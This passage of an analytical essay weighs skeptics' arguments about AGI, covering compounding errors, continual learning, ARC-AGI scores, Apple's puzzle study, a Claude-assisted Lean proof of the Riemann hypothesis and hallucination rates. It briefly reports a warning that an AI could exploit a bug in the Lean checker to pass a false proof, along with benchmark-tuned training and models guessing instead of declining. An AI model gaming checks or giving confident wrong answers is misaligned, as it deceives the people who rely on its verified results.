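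Long tasks are hard for a system that plans only in small movements. Someone travelling from New York to Paris first decides to go to the airport, and works out later how to get up from the chair. AMI is developing a layered version, H-JEPA, which is meant to plan at several levels of detail at once. The company's first official partner is Nabla, whose software writes medical notes for doctors, and heise online's *World model instead of LLM* reports that AMI also hopes to work with manufacturers and biomedical and robotics companies. A customer can want AMI's help with robots without believing that physics is a route to general intelligence. AMI's results so far show that a small model can learn useful physics from video, but they don't establish that broader claim.

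### Do errors multiply?

In talks in 2023, LeCun argued mathematically that language models were doomed. If a model goes wrong at each step with probability *e*, independently of the other steps, and can never recover, it completes *n* steps correctly with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* = 0.01, the chance of success is 37% at 100 steps but only about 0.004% at 1,000. LeCun applied this to tokens, and a long answer can contain thousands of them. He concluded that better training could reduce *e* but not remove the exponential decay.

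The arithmetic is correct, so any reply has to deny an assumption, and the easiest one to deny is that errors are permanent. If the model catches and repairs a fraction *c* of them, the chance of a fatal error per step falls to *e*(1 − *c*). With *c* = 0.95 and *e* still at 0.01, that chance is 0.0005, and a run of 1,000 steps succeeds about 61% of the time. The success rate still falls exponentially, but it takes 20 times as many steps to fall as far. However, this result depends as much on the assumed numbers as the original argument does. A model that catches only half of its errors gets through 1,000 steps 0.7% of the time, and a model may well miss a mistake for the same reason that it made it. This is why agents do much better when something outside the model, such as a set of tests or a proof checker, finds the errors.

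The assumption that errors are independent matters even if the model never corrects its mistakes. If the error rate per step is 0.001 on half of all tasks and 0.019 on the other half, the average is still 0.01. Over 1,000 steps, the model succeeds on 37% of the first half and almost none of the second. Its overall success rate is about 18%, roughly 4,000 times LeCun's figure. When errors are concentrated in particular tasks, we can infer very little from the average error rate about how long a model can work.

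Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, are hard to reconcile with the original argument. If every additional token added a fixed risk of an unrecoverable mistake, longer answers should be worse. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a reasoning model by rewarding it for correct final answers. Over the course of training, the model wrote longer chains and began, without any demonstration, to re-examine earlier steps. Its score on a US high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

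Evidence from agents is more mixed. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in time a human expert would need) that the model completes half the time. If agents faced a constant risk of failure per minute, the horizon for 80% success would be 32% (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) of the horizon for 50%. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that a constant risk fitted METR's early results reasonably well, which supports LeCun's picture. But for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. A constant risk would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. So the model was failing some short tasks and finishing some very long ones, much as in the example with two kinds of task. This is a problem for anyone who needs reliability, but it does not match the exponential decline in success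 that LeCun described.

According to French Tech Journal, LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another longstanding critic, have since said they meant a "pure LLM" when they described the technology's limits. That fairly describes the model the 2023 argument assumed, which writes each token once and never revises it. But the claim is much less interesting when it covers only pure language models. The leading companies now sell systems that reason at length, run code and check their work, and the argument is little help in predicting when those systems will reach AGI.

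### Sutton on goals and consequences

Sutton made his case on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025. He thinks a language model learns to predict what a person would say, while an intelligent agent needs to predict what will happen. A student who has read thousands of old medical records, for example, might correctly predict that a doctor would bleed a feverish patient without knowing whether the patient would get better.

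He adds that imitation gives a system no goal. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in the world, and he doesn't count predicting the next word as such a goal because the prediction changes nothing outside the model. In his view, a model without a goal has no basis for judging the consequences of its actions, because no action is better or worse than another. It can't discover that it gave bad advice, whereas an animal looking for food learns whether its actions worked by finding food or going hungry.

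The method Sutton is best known for, temporal-difference learning, shows what he thinks learning should look like. The agent keeps an estimate *V*(*s*) of how well things are likely to turn out from its present situation *s*. After an action that brings a reward *r* and leads to a new situation *s*′, it computes

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. If δ is positive, things went better than expected and the agent becomes more inclined to repeat the action. Suppose a chess program thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, makes a move, sees the reply, and now thinks it has 40%. With no reward until the end of the game and γ = 1, δ is −0.2, so the program can mark that move down at once, whether or not it goes on to win. This addresses Karpathy's complaint that reinforcement learning credits every step of a successful attempt equally,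 provided that the estimates are good. For chess they can be. Nobody has found equally good estimates for a half-written essay or a business negotiation.

Patel objected that imitation could be the starting point for learning from experience. A pre-trained model can occasionally solve a hard mathematics problem, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes, as it did for the models that achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Sutton thought mathematics was a special case because a system can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions by computing, but has to interact with the world to discover how it works.

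Patel seems to have the stronger argument about goals. A model that gets a reward when its code passes the tests has a goal during training and learns from the consequences of its actions, even if its world is a code repository. Sutton's objection applies fully only to pre-training, which is no longer the whole process. His argument is stronger when he says that the learning stops, because once the company releases the model, its weights stay the same however many times a customer corrects it.

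Many people who build language models cite Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, in which he argued that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Language models do exploit computing power, but they also depend on human writing, and Sutton expects systems that generate their own data through experience to overtake them. LeCun would disagree with part of this. He has long held that a system should learn most of what it knows by observation, with only a small contribution from rewards, so a critic of language models can't simply combine the two men's arguments.

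### Learning after training ends

Continual learning, the ability to learn from experience after training has ended and retain what was learned, was on Karpathy's list of what agents lacked. It is difficult because a neural network stores everything in the same weights. An update that teaches it a customer's filing system also slightly changes the weights it uses for French grammar, and many such updates can erase old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

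Networks can also lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a series of 2,000 tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of picture. Its accuracy reached up to 89% on early tasks but was only 77% by the end, about the same as a far simpler model's. They largely fixed the problem by continually resetting a few of the network's least useful units. Nobody has shown that this method works for a commercial language model with a trillion weights.

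Companies use substitutes in the meantime. The most direct is a long context, which means leaving everything the agent has seen in its prompt. This works well for a while but then takes a lot of memory. At the 320 kilobytes per token that Patel cited for Llama 3, a million tokens take up 320 gigabytes of working memory. An agent that handled 100,000 tokens an hour through a 2,000-hour working year would need 64 terabytes. Newer designs store much less per token, but an agent still can't keep everything it sees over a whole career in its prompt.

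So agents also write notes, which they or another program can search later. Notes take few resources and last indefinitely, and a manager can read them. But the agent has to know what will turn out to be important and be able to put it into words, and even an employee who has spent a year with a difficult client knows things that aren't in the client's file.

The third substitute is retraining. A company collects records of what went wrong and trains the next version on them, so every copy of the model benefits. No human employee can pass on experience so completely. But retraining takes weeks or months, and a company is unlikely to retrain its flagship model just because one law firm prefers its contracts in a certain style.

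GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are the clearest measure of how far the first two go. Its near-perfect score when it could keep its earlier reasoning is hard to reconcile with the view that a model with fixed weights can't learn from experience at all, because it did learn within a game. It scored much lower when it had only the notes it had chosen to write, which shows how much the notes left out. The games are short and have definite rules, so neither score is much evidence of how the model would do in a job that lasts for months.

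Work material was harder, at least for earlier models. In CL-bench, from February 2026, researchers at Tencent and Fudan University tested ten leading models on tasks that depended on long documents. The documents contained information the models could not have learned in training, such as invented legal systems and manuals for new products. The models solved 17% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 24%. Astra is much more capable than any of these models, so the scores are a poor guide to what models can do at the end of the year. They do show that a model can have information in its prompt without having learned to use it.

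### Superintelligence without a driving licence

On 22 November 2026, two days after the release of Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Elon Musk announced on X that superintelligence had clearly arrived. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote the same day that superintelligence was arriving soon and that people might lose control of it. LeCun replied to Musk with mock surprise that the world had superintelligence but still no level-5 self-driving cars. According to the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026), he added that a 17-year-old learns to drive with 20 hours of practice, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

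Level 5, the top of the car industry's automation scale, means a car can drive itself anywhere a person could. A level-4 car drives itself only in certain areas or conditions. Musk once predicted that Teslas would reach level 5 in 2021, but Andhrajyothy puts the company's newest vehicle, the Cybercab, at level 4, so LeCun was right about the cars.

Level-4 cars are nevertheless a success. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and the company calculates that they had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have over the same distance in the same places. Early in 2026 they were giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. They still depend on people when something unusual happens. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent remote staff so many requests to confirm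 what to do at dead traffic lights that the staff fell behind, and stopped cars blocked junctions.

The teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours is better evidence that machines learn slowly than that they drive badly. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009 and did not offer the general public driverless rides until 2020. LeCun would agree that the teenager's 20 hours follow 17 years of watching moving objects and interacting with them, since he thinks people acquire their world model in those years.

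Household robots are much further behind. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid for the home, and planned to have a remote human operator guide it through chores it hadn't learned. That winter, the winning entry in the BEHAVIOR challenge, a contest with 50 simulated household tasks, earned 26% of the available credit. Andhrajyothy adds that Musk recently acknowledged unsolved problems with the safety, design and durability of Tesla's Optimus robot, and expects production to be slow. At AMI's 70% success rate for moving a single object, a robot would clear ten things from a table without a failure about 3% of the time. It could pick up most of the things it dropped and try again, but glasses might break.

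Some of the progress comes from the models LeCun wants to replace. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The robot's control system, π0.5, started from a model trained on text and images from the internet, and the company found that this general knowledge helped the robot cope with unfamiliar objects. Text seems to be a useful starting point for learning about the physical world, even though it may leave much of it out.

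How much this counts against AGI depends on whether AGI includes physical work. It does under the definition Karpathy remembered from OpenAI's early days, and the state of robotics alone then shows that AGI hasn't arrived. If AGI means only intellectual work, LeCun needs a further argument that a system which can't load a dishwasher will also fail at law or biology. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that current AI only reproduces the knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. Computers can check answers most easily in those two fields, and neither requires a body. The strength of his case therefore depends largely on how much other intellectual work resembles them.

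## Does success on tests carry over to unfamiliar problems?

LeCun exempted mathematics and software development from his complaint that AI only reproduces existing knowledge, but he left open whether success in those fields carries over to others. Many skeptics doubt that it does. A student who has worked through every past exam paper can do very well in the exam but badly in the job that follows. Language models have been trained on more past papers than any student has seen, so a high score may show only that the test resembled the training material.

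Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly when they resemble its training material and 30% when they don't. If nine in ten questions on a test are familiar, it scores 88.5%. In a job where only half the problems are familiar, it gets 62.5% of them right. The score is accurate for that test, but a company that adopted the model because of it would be disappointed. The strength of this argument depends on how much worse real models do on unfamiliar problems than on familiar ones.

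### Why models might generalize badly

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that doing well on tests is very different from being able to solve unfamiliar problems. In 1998 he trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When he gave them an odd number such as 1111, they produced 1110. A child would have worked out that the rule was to copy. But training adjusts the connections to each output digit separately, and the last digit was 0 in every example, so the networks learned to produce a final 0 for any input. Marcus concluded that neural networks do well within the range of their training examples but are unreliable outside it. He wants to combine them with software that handles explicit rules.

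Marcus thinks language models have the same weakness. *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* calls them great on "familiar problems with no wrinkles" and suspect on everything else. He pointed to a contest where models were tested within six hours, before any company could prepare for the problems, and did far worse than usual. But in July 2025 models earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems were also new. What counts as unfamiliar is hard to define for a system trained on most of the internet. Unless Marcus defines it in advance, he can explain any result by deciding afterward whether the problem was familiar.

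François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library and co-founded ARC Prize, offered a definition that avoids some of this trouble. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because a developer can buy skill with enough practice or programming. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

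intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

If two programs start with the same built-in knowledge, and one reaches a certain level at chess after a hundred games while the other needs ten million, the first is more intelligent by this measure. Chollet defines the quantities in his formula using the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a given result. Nobody can compute that length in general, so the formula can guide the design of a test but can't produce a score.

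Chollet harshly criticized the industry's enthusiasm for language models in 2024, saying that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He argued that OpenAI's success had drawn researchers away from other ideas and led the big laboratories to stop publishing their best work.

The same complaint carries more weight coming from Ilya Sutskever, who as OpenAI's chief scientist did as much as anyone to make language models bigger. He left to found Safe Superintelligence, and told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes the best in the field with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expects the second student to have the better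 career, and he thinks models resemble the first.

Sutskever also offered an explanation for why models do so well on tests. Companies want good benchmark results when they release a model, so they choose reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the benchmarks. The model improves at those tasks and less at everything else. His example was a coding model that fixes one bug, introduces a second, and brings back the first when the user complains. He had no settled explanation for why people need so little practice. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, so even he did not rule out AGI in the near term.

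### How the ARC-AGI tests limit practice

Chollet built his first test to go with the 2019 paper. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one task, the first grid of each pair has crooked green outlines on a black background. In the second grid, the black cells inside closed outlines have turned yellow, while those inside outlines with a gap stay black. The test-taker must get every cell of the answer right.

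A child can do this with no knowledge beyond shapes, counting and the idea of inside and outside. Chollet restricted the tasks to such ideas so that training on more internet text wouldn't help, and he kept the test tasks secret so that nobody could memorise the answers. ARC Prize followed this version, now known as ARC-AGI-1, with a harder set of grid puzzles in March 2025 and the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) traces the first scores on the games, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the December results.

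| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 87.5% |
| | February 2026 | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Winner of ARC Prize's contest | 24.03% |
| | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| | December 2026 | Fields Model, winner of the contest | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
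| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% with notes only; 99.9% with its reasoning kept |
| | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% with notes only; 100% with its reasoning kept |
| | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% with notes only |

(The contest entries ran offline on limited hardware, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with those of the big companies' models.)

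The first test lasted five years before a model passed 85%. The second lasted about eleven months before a model came within half a point of that mark, and the third lasted less than six months if we count the more generous setup. Models solved the original puzzles by reasoning at length before answering. Models that didn't reason this way still did poorly on them in March 2026, which supports Chollet's old view that pre-training alone would not be enough.

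Keeping the tasks secret prevents memorisation, but a company can still generate thousands of grid puzzles in the same style and train on them. OpenAI had included three quarters of the public training puzzles in o3's training. According to Faisal, a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, which is higher than the contest winner of a year earlier scored on the private set. A network that small can't have learned much about anything else, so part of what the test measures is evidently skill at grid puzzles.

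The strongest entries also relied heavily on preparation. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard using an openly available language model and four modest graphics processors. Several agents write and test programs for each puzzle, and another agent reviews their answers. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, the system scored 75.56%. Each agent tries a few moves at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out. The system never trains on the test games, but Frieder attributes the results to many separate design and training choices, which is quite different from solving an unfamiliar puzzle without preparation.

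The games are better evidence of learning because the rules change from one to the next. In a maze game, ARC Prize let Astra write its own code. Astra started with a program for finding paths, then added rules for fighting guards and later a model of how the patrols moved. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against the screen. Even in the setup without code, it invented an algebra-like shorthand for recording where things were and what it planned to do.

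Zeng and colleagues showed how much a harness can contribute to this. Their harness makes a model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games in the ordinary setup and 95.35% with the harness. When a game scored below 80, the researchers reran it at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. This inflates the second figure somewhat, but it is still about seven times the first, with the same weights. A defender of the model can say that it already had the ability. Marcus could answer that the researchers supplied the scientific method, which is the part that carries over to new problems. By September that answer was much weaker, because Astra scored even higher when ARC Prize let it keep its own reasoning, as any human player does.

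ARC Prize is planning a fourth version of its test for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, because the current games have fixed rules and goals.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, the best-known experimental case against reasoning models. They tested the models on puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging blocks.

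The Apple team compared reasoning models with similar models that answered straight away. On easy puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well or better. Reasoning helped at medium difficulty, but beyond a certain puzzle size the accuracy of both kinds of model dropped to zero. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, although they had plenty left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, so that they only had to follow it, made almost no difference.

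Marcus, in *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, said the study supported what he had been arguing for years. The best-known reply to the study came from the researcher Alex Lawsen, who listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. He objected that the models had to write out every move, and that some explicitly stopped because the list was getting too long. When he asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, the models could write one. He also found that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, yet the Apple team had marked the models wrong for failing to solve it.

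Lawsen was clearly right about the river puzzle, but the length of the answers explains fewer of the failures than he suggested. At about ten tokens a move, a Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks needs over 300,000 tokens, more than the models could write. Ten disks need only about 10,000, and the models were already failing at that size. They also failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

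Marcus thought the study had survived the criticism and showed that models still couldn't handle anything unfamiliar. But the Tower of Hanoi is one of the most familiar puzzles in computer science, and its solution is in many textbooks. The models had learned the method but couldn't follow it for a thousand moves without a mistake. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete 1,023 moves only about 36% of the time. The study is therefore better evidence about the reliability of models in early 2025 than about generalization. The river puzzle supports Marcus more strongly, because the models failed at it after only a few moves.

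### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is hardly a familiar problem, since nobody had solved it in 167 years. It concerns how regularly the prime numbers occur. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that we can estimate how many primes there are below any limit by treating each whole number *x* as having a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime and adding up the chances. Below one trillion, there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the estimate is too high by about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit, so for a trillion it can't exceed about 1.1 million.

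On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier ones. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

Aaronson warned that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit a flaw in Lean itself, since earlier bugs had let through proofs that 0 = 1. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled this out within a day. They confirmed that the theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Then they exported the proof in a form that could not run hidden code and gave it to several checkers written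 in different programming languages. Two of these checkers have been proven never to accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is sound. The proof is correct, and a separate check in Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) found that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Two days after the release, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, but argued that people were drawing the wrong conclusions from it. He said that a brilliant mathematician had guided the work, that it depended on tools other fields don't have, and that it offered little reason to expect similar success elsewhere.

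### How much did the mathematician matter?

Marcus wrote that current AI could not have proved the hypothesis by itself, and that Alpöge had steered it for months. The first claim has some support. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried the Riemann hypothesis on request and failed. It did find a new result about a related question, which it offered to write up and recommended that a human number theorist check. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

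"Months" needs some qualification. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites Alpöge's own timeline of about six weeks, from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result that he built on, to 16 November. But Alpöge had been working with Claude for longer, and had been preparing for this problem since he was a student. He says he guided the two of them to the right setting, a simpler problem where two ideas could combine, and that Claude then far outpaced him. The last part of the argument uses mathematics in which he says he has little mastery.

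Marcus added that a real AGI wouldn't have needed him. That doesn't follow, because doctoral students often need a supervisor to suggest a promising approach, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence.

AI had also produced major results with less help. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarises OpenAI's September work on a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. About 10,000 agents took 88 hours to solve one version of the problem and another 17 to write and check the solution in Lean. However, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster questioned whether private work that he and Alpöge had done with OpenAI's coding tool had informed the company's effort. OpenAI denies that it did.

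Anthropic's result on 3-SAT is cleaner. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on *n* yes-or-no choices, each involving three of them, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find whether any combination of choices meets every condition. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, and the best earlier method took about 1.307ⁿ. Most computer scientists believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time must grow by some fixed factor with each additional choice. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) refuted it. The new method's running time is 2 raised to a power that becomes negligible compared with *n* as *n* grows, so on large enough problems it is faster than any method whose time grows by a fixed factor per choice. An internal version of Claude found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI's AI independently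 refuted the same hypothesis.

Marcus may be right that nobody could have typed in "solve Riemann" and got the answer in November. But his point was already out of date when he made it, at least as a limit on what AI can discover without a mathematician. OpenAI also gave a model thousands of open problems in October, mostly with a single prompt for each.

### What the proof checker contributed

Marcus makes a better point when he says the proof relied on tools that most other fields lack. Mathlib, the library the proof builds on, contains more than two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over several years, and medicine and business have nothing like it. Formal checking is also straightforward in mathematics but difficult almost everywhere else. Aaronson gives some evidence that this checking matters. By the time of the announcement, authors had retracted several AI results that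 came without a Lean certificate, but none that came with one.

Lean checks proofs much as a good set of tests checks a coding agent's work, and this can make up for a very low success rate. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a correct proof on each attempt has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one in 5,000 independent attempts. A doctor who asked the same model about a patient would have no comparable way to reject wrong answers and, at the same success rate, would get a good answer one time in a thousand.

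But a checker only rejects bad proofs. Something still has to come up with a good one, and nobody had ever written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for the model to copy. That is hard to reconcile with Marcus's 2025 statement that models are suspect on anything unfamiliar. He could say that the individual steps were familiar and only the combination was new, but that is also true of much human mathematics.

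Marcus also complained that the proof was 250,000 pages long and that he had heard of no new techniques in it. The criticism of its length was fair at the time, but three days later, on 25 November, a version of 76,000 lines appeared, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein has confirmed that it checks. Alpöge also describes new ideas in the proof, including one of Claude's about how many times to repeat a key construction, which he expects to astonish other mathematicians. Nobody fully understands the argument yet. By 22 November, Rubinstein's draft explanation was 265 pages long and still reduced the hypothesis to 13 other statements, for which readers had to rely on the Lean code.

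### Does it transfer?

For Marcus, the closest comparison is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and led to little else. One important weakness of the analogy is that Deep Blue could only play chess, because engineers designed its chips and scoring rules for that, while Claude is a general model that also writes software and drafts letters. Claude's mathematical ability could still fail to carry over, but its design doesn't guarantee that failure the way Deep Blue's did.

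GPT-5.6 Sol's results from earlier in the year seem at first to support Marcus. The model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines, but did badly on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that this puzzled the company too, which then found that letting the model keep its reasoning between moves and summarise long sessions tripled its score. Part of the apparent failure to transfer was therefore a failure of memory. The tripled score was still far below an ordinary person's, so some of the failure to transfer was real, though Astra removed most of it within two months.

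Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, reaches the opposite conclusion to Marcus. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He adds that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, so the companies can't just have picked a famous problem that happened to suit machines.

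Marcus and Yudkowsky both think the method works where someone can test the answer. They disagree about how many fields meet that condition, but Yudkowsky's argument needs only one, AI research, to meet it. Many experiments in that field do produce a numerical result, as Karpathy's did when his agents tuned a small language model. Marcus has a stronger case about contracts and tax returns. He quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn, who said that solving the hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract better. LeCun makes a similar point in his reply to Musk about self-driving cars.

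Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in perhaps their hardest mental pursuit. If so, what is hard for people is very different from what is hard for machines. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, observes that AI could do superhuman research before it could act independently across the real world, although companies were training models for both. We would expect this if generalization were uneven. This pattern supports most of Marcus's conclusion about the present, but it is little evidence of how long the unevenness will last.

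### Wrong guesses

When no checker exists for a model's answers, users need the model to decline questions it can't answer correctly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than declining, among all those it failed to answer correctly.

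Artificial Analysis put the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). Its earlier *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon at an unstated setting.

These rates are shares of the questions a model can't answer correctly, not of all questions. If two models each knew the answers to 60 questions out of 100, the one with a rate of 59% would give about 24 wrong answers and decline 16 times, while the one with a rate of 4% would give only one or two wrong answers. A user who can't check the answers would find the second model far more useful.

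Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an explanation for such guessing in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a model that is only 10% sure gains on average by guessing. If a wrong answer loses a point, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, and the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. Developers who train models to do well on the first kind of test are training them to guess when they don't know the answer.

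Marcus says that current AI isn't trustworthy enough for many applications. The rates at which Astra and Opus guess wrongly when they lack an answer support him, since these are among the strongest models anyone can buy. Google's models have low rates, which makes it hard to argue that such guessing is an unavoidable feature of language models. A low rate also doesn't imply skill at unfamiliar problems. Gemini 4 Argon, with only its notes to rely on, scored 49.8% on ARC-AGI-3, about 20 points below GPT-6.2 Astra, which guesses wrongly far more often.

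## Would more capable AI change work and the economy quickly?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the economy to take decades to absorb more capable AI, even if a company fixes every weakness described so far and releases a model that learns on the job, copes with unfamiliar problems and rarely guesses. They explain why in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they do expect AI to transform the economy eventually.

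### From a model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies build products with it. People and firms decide whether to use the products, and then comes diffusion, the slower process in which firms reorganize and laws and habits change. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, listed how to measure each stage and what holds it back:

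| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials with working professionals | Models are more capable than they are reliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users have to learn what works and what is safe |
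| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organizations, laws and norms change slowly |

The essay's best example of a failed product is the medical software company Epic's program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests its predictions relied partly on diagnoses doctors had already made. A better algorithm would have had the same flaw, and Epic needed experience in real hospitals to find it.

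Products that can do serious harm need a lot of experience from real use. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, taught itself superhuman chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars have taken more than two decades. These cars also improve by driving and learning from the results, but their makers can't put a million untested cars on the road. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra described a double delay, in which developers have to wait for real failures to learn from and customers may not want to be test subjects.

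People who have access to a working product may still use it very little. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so little that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The essay estimates the resulting gain in labor productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, assuming that an hour of work with AI produces about 25% more than an hour without it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in September 2025, reports that almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day.

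### The electric factory

The historical case for slow diffusion rests mainly on the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how manufacturers switched from this system to electric motors that drove individual machines between 1880 and 1930. Many owners first swapped the steam engine for one large motor but kept the shafts, which gained them little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. This new layout required new buildings, new ways of managing and differently trained workers.

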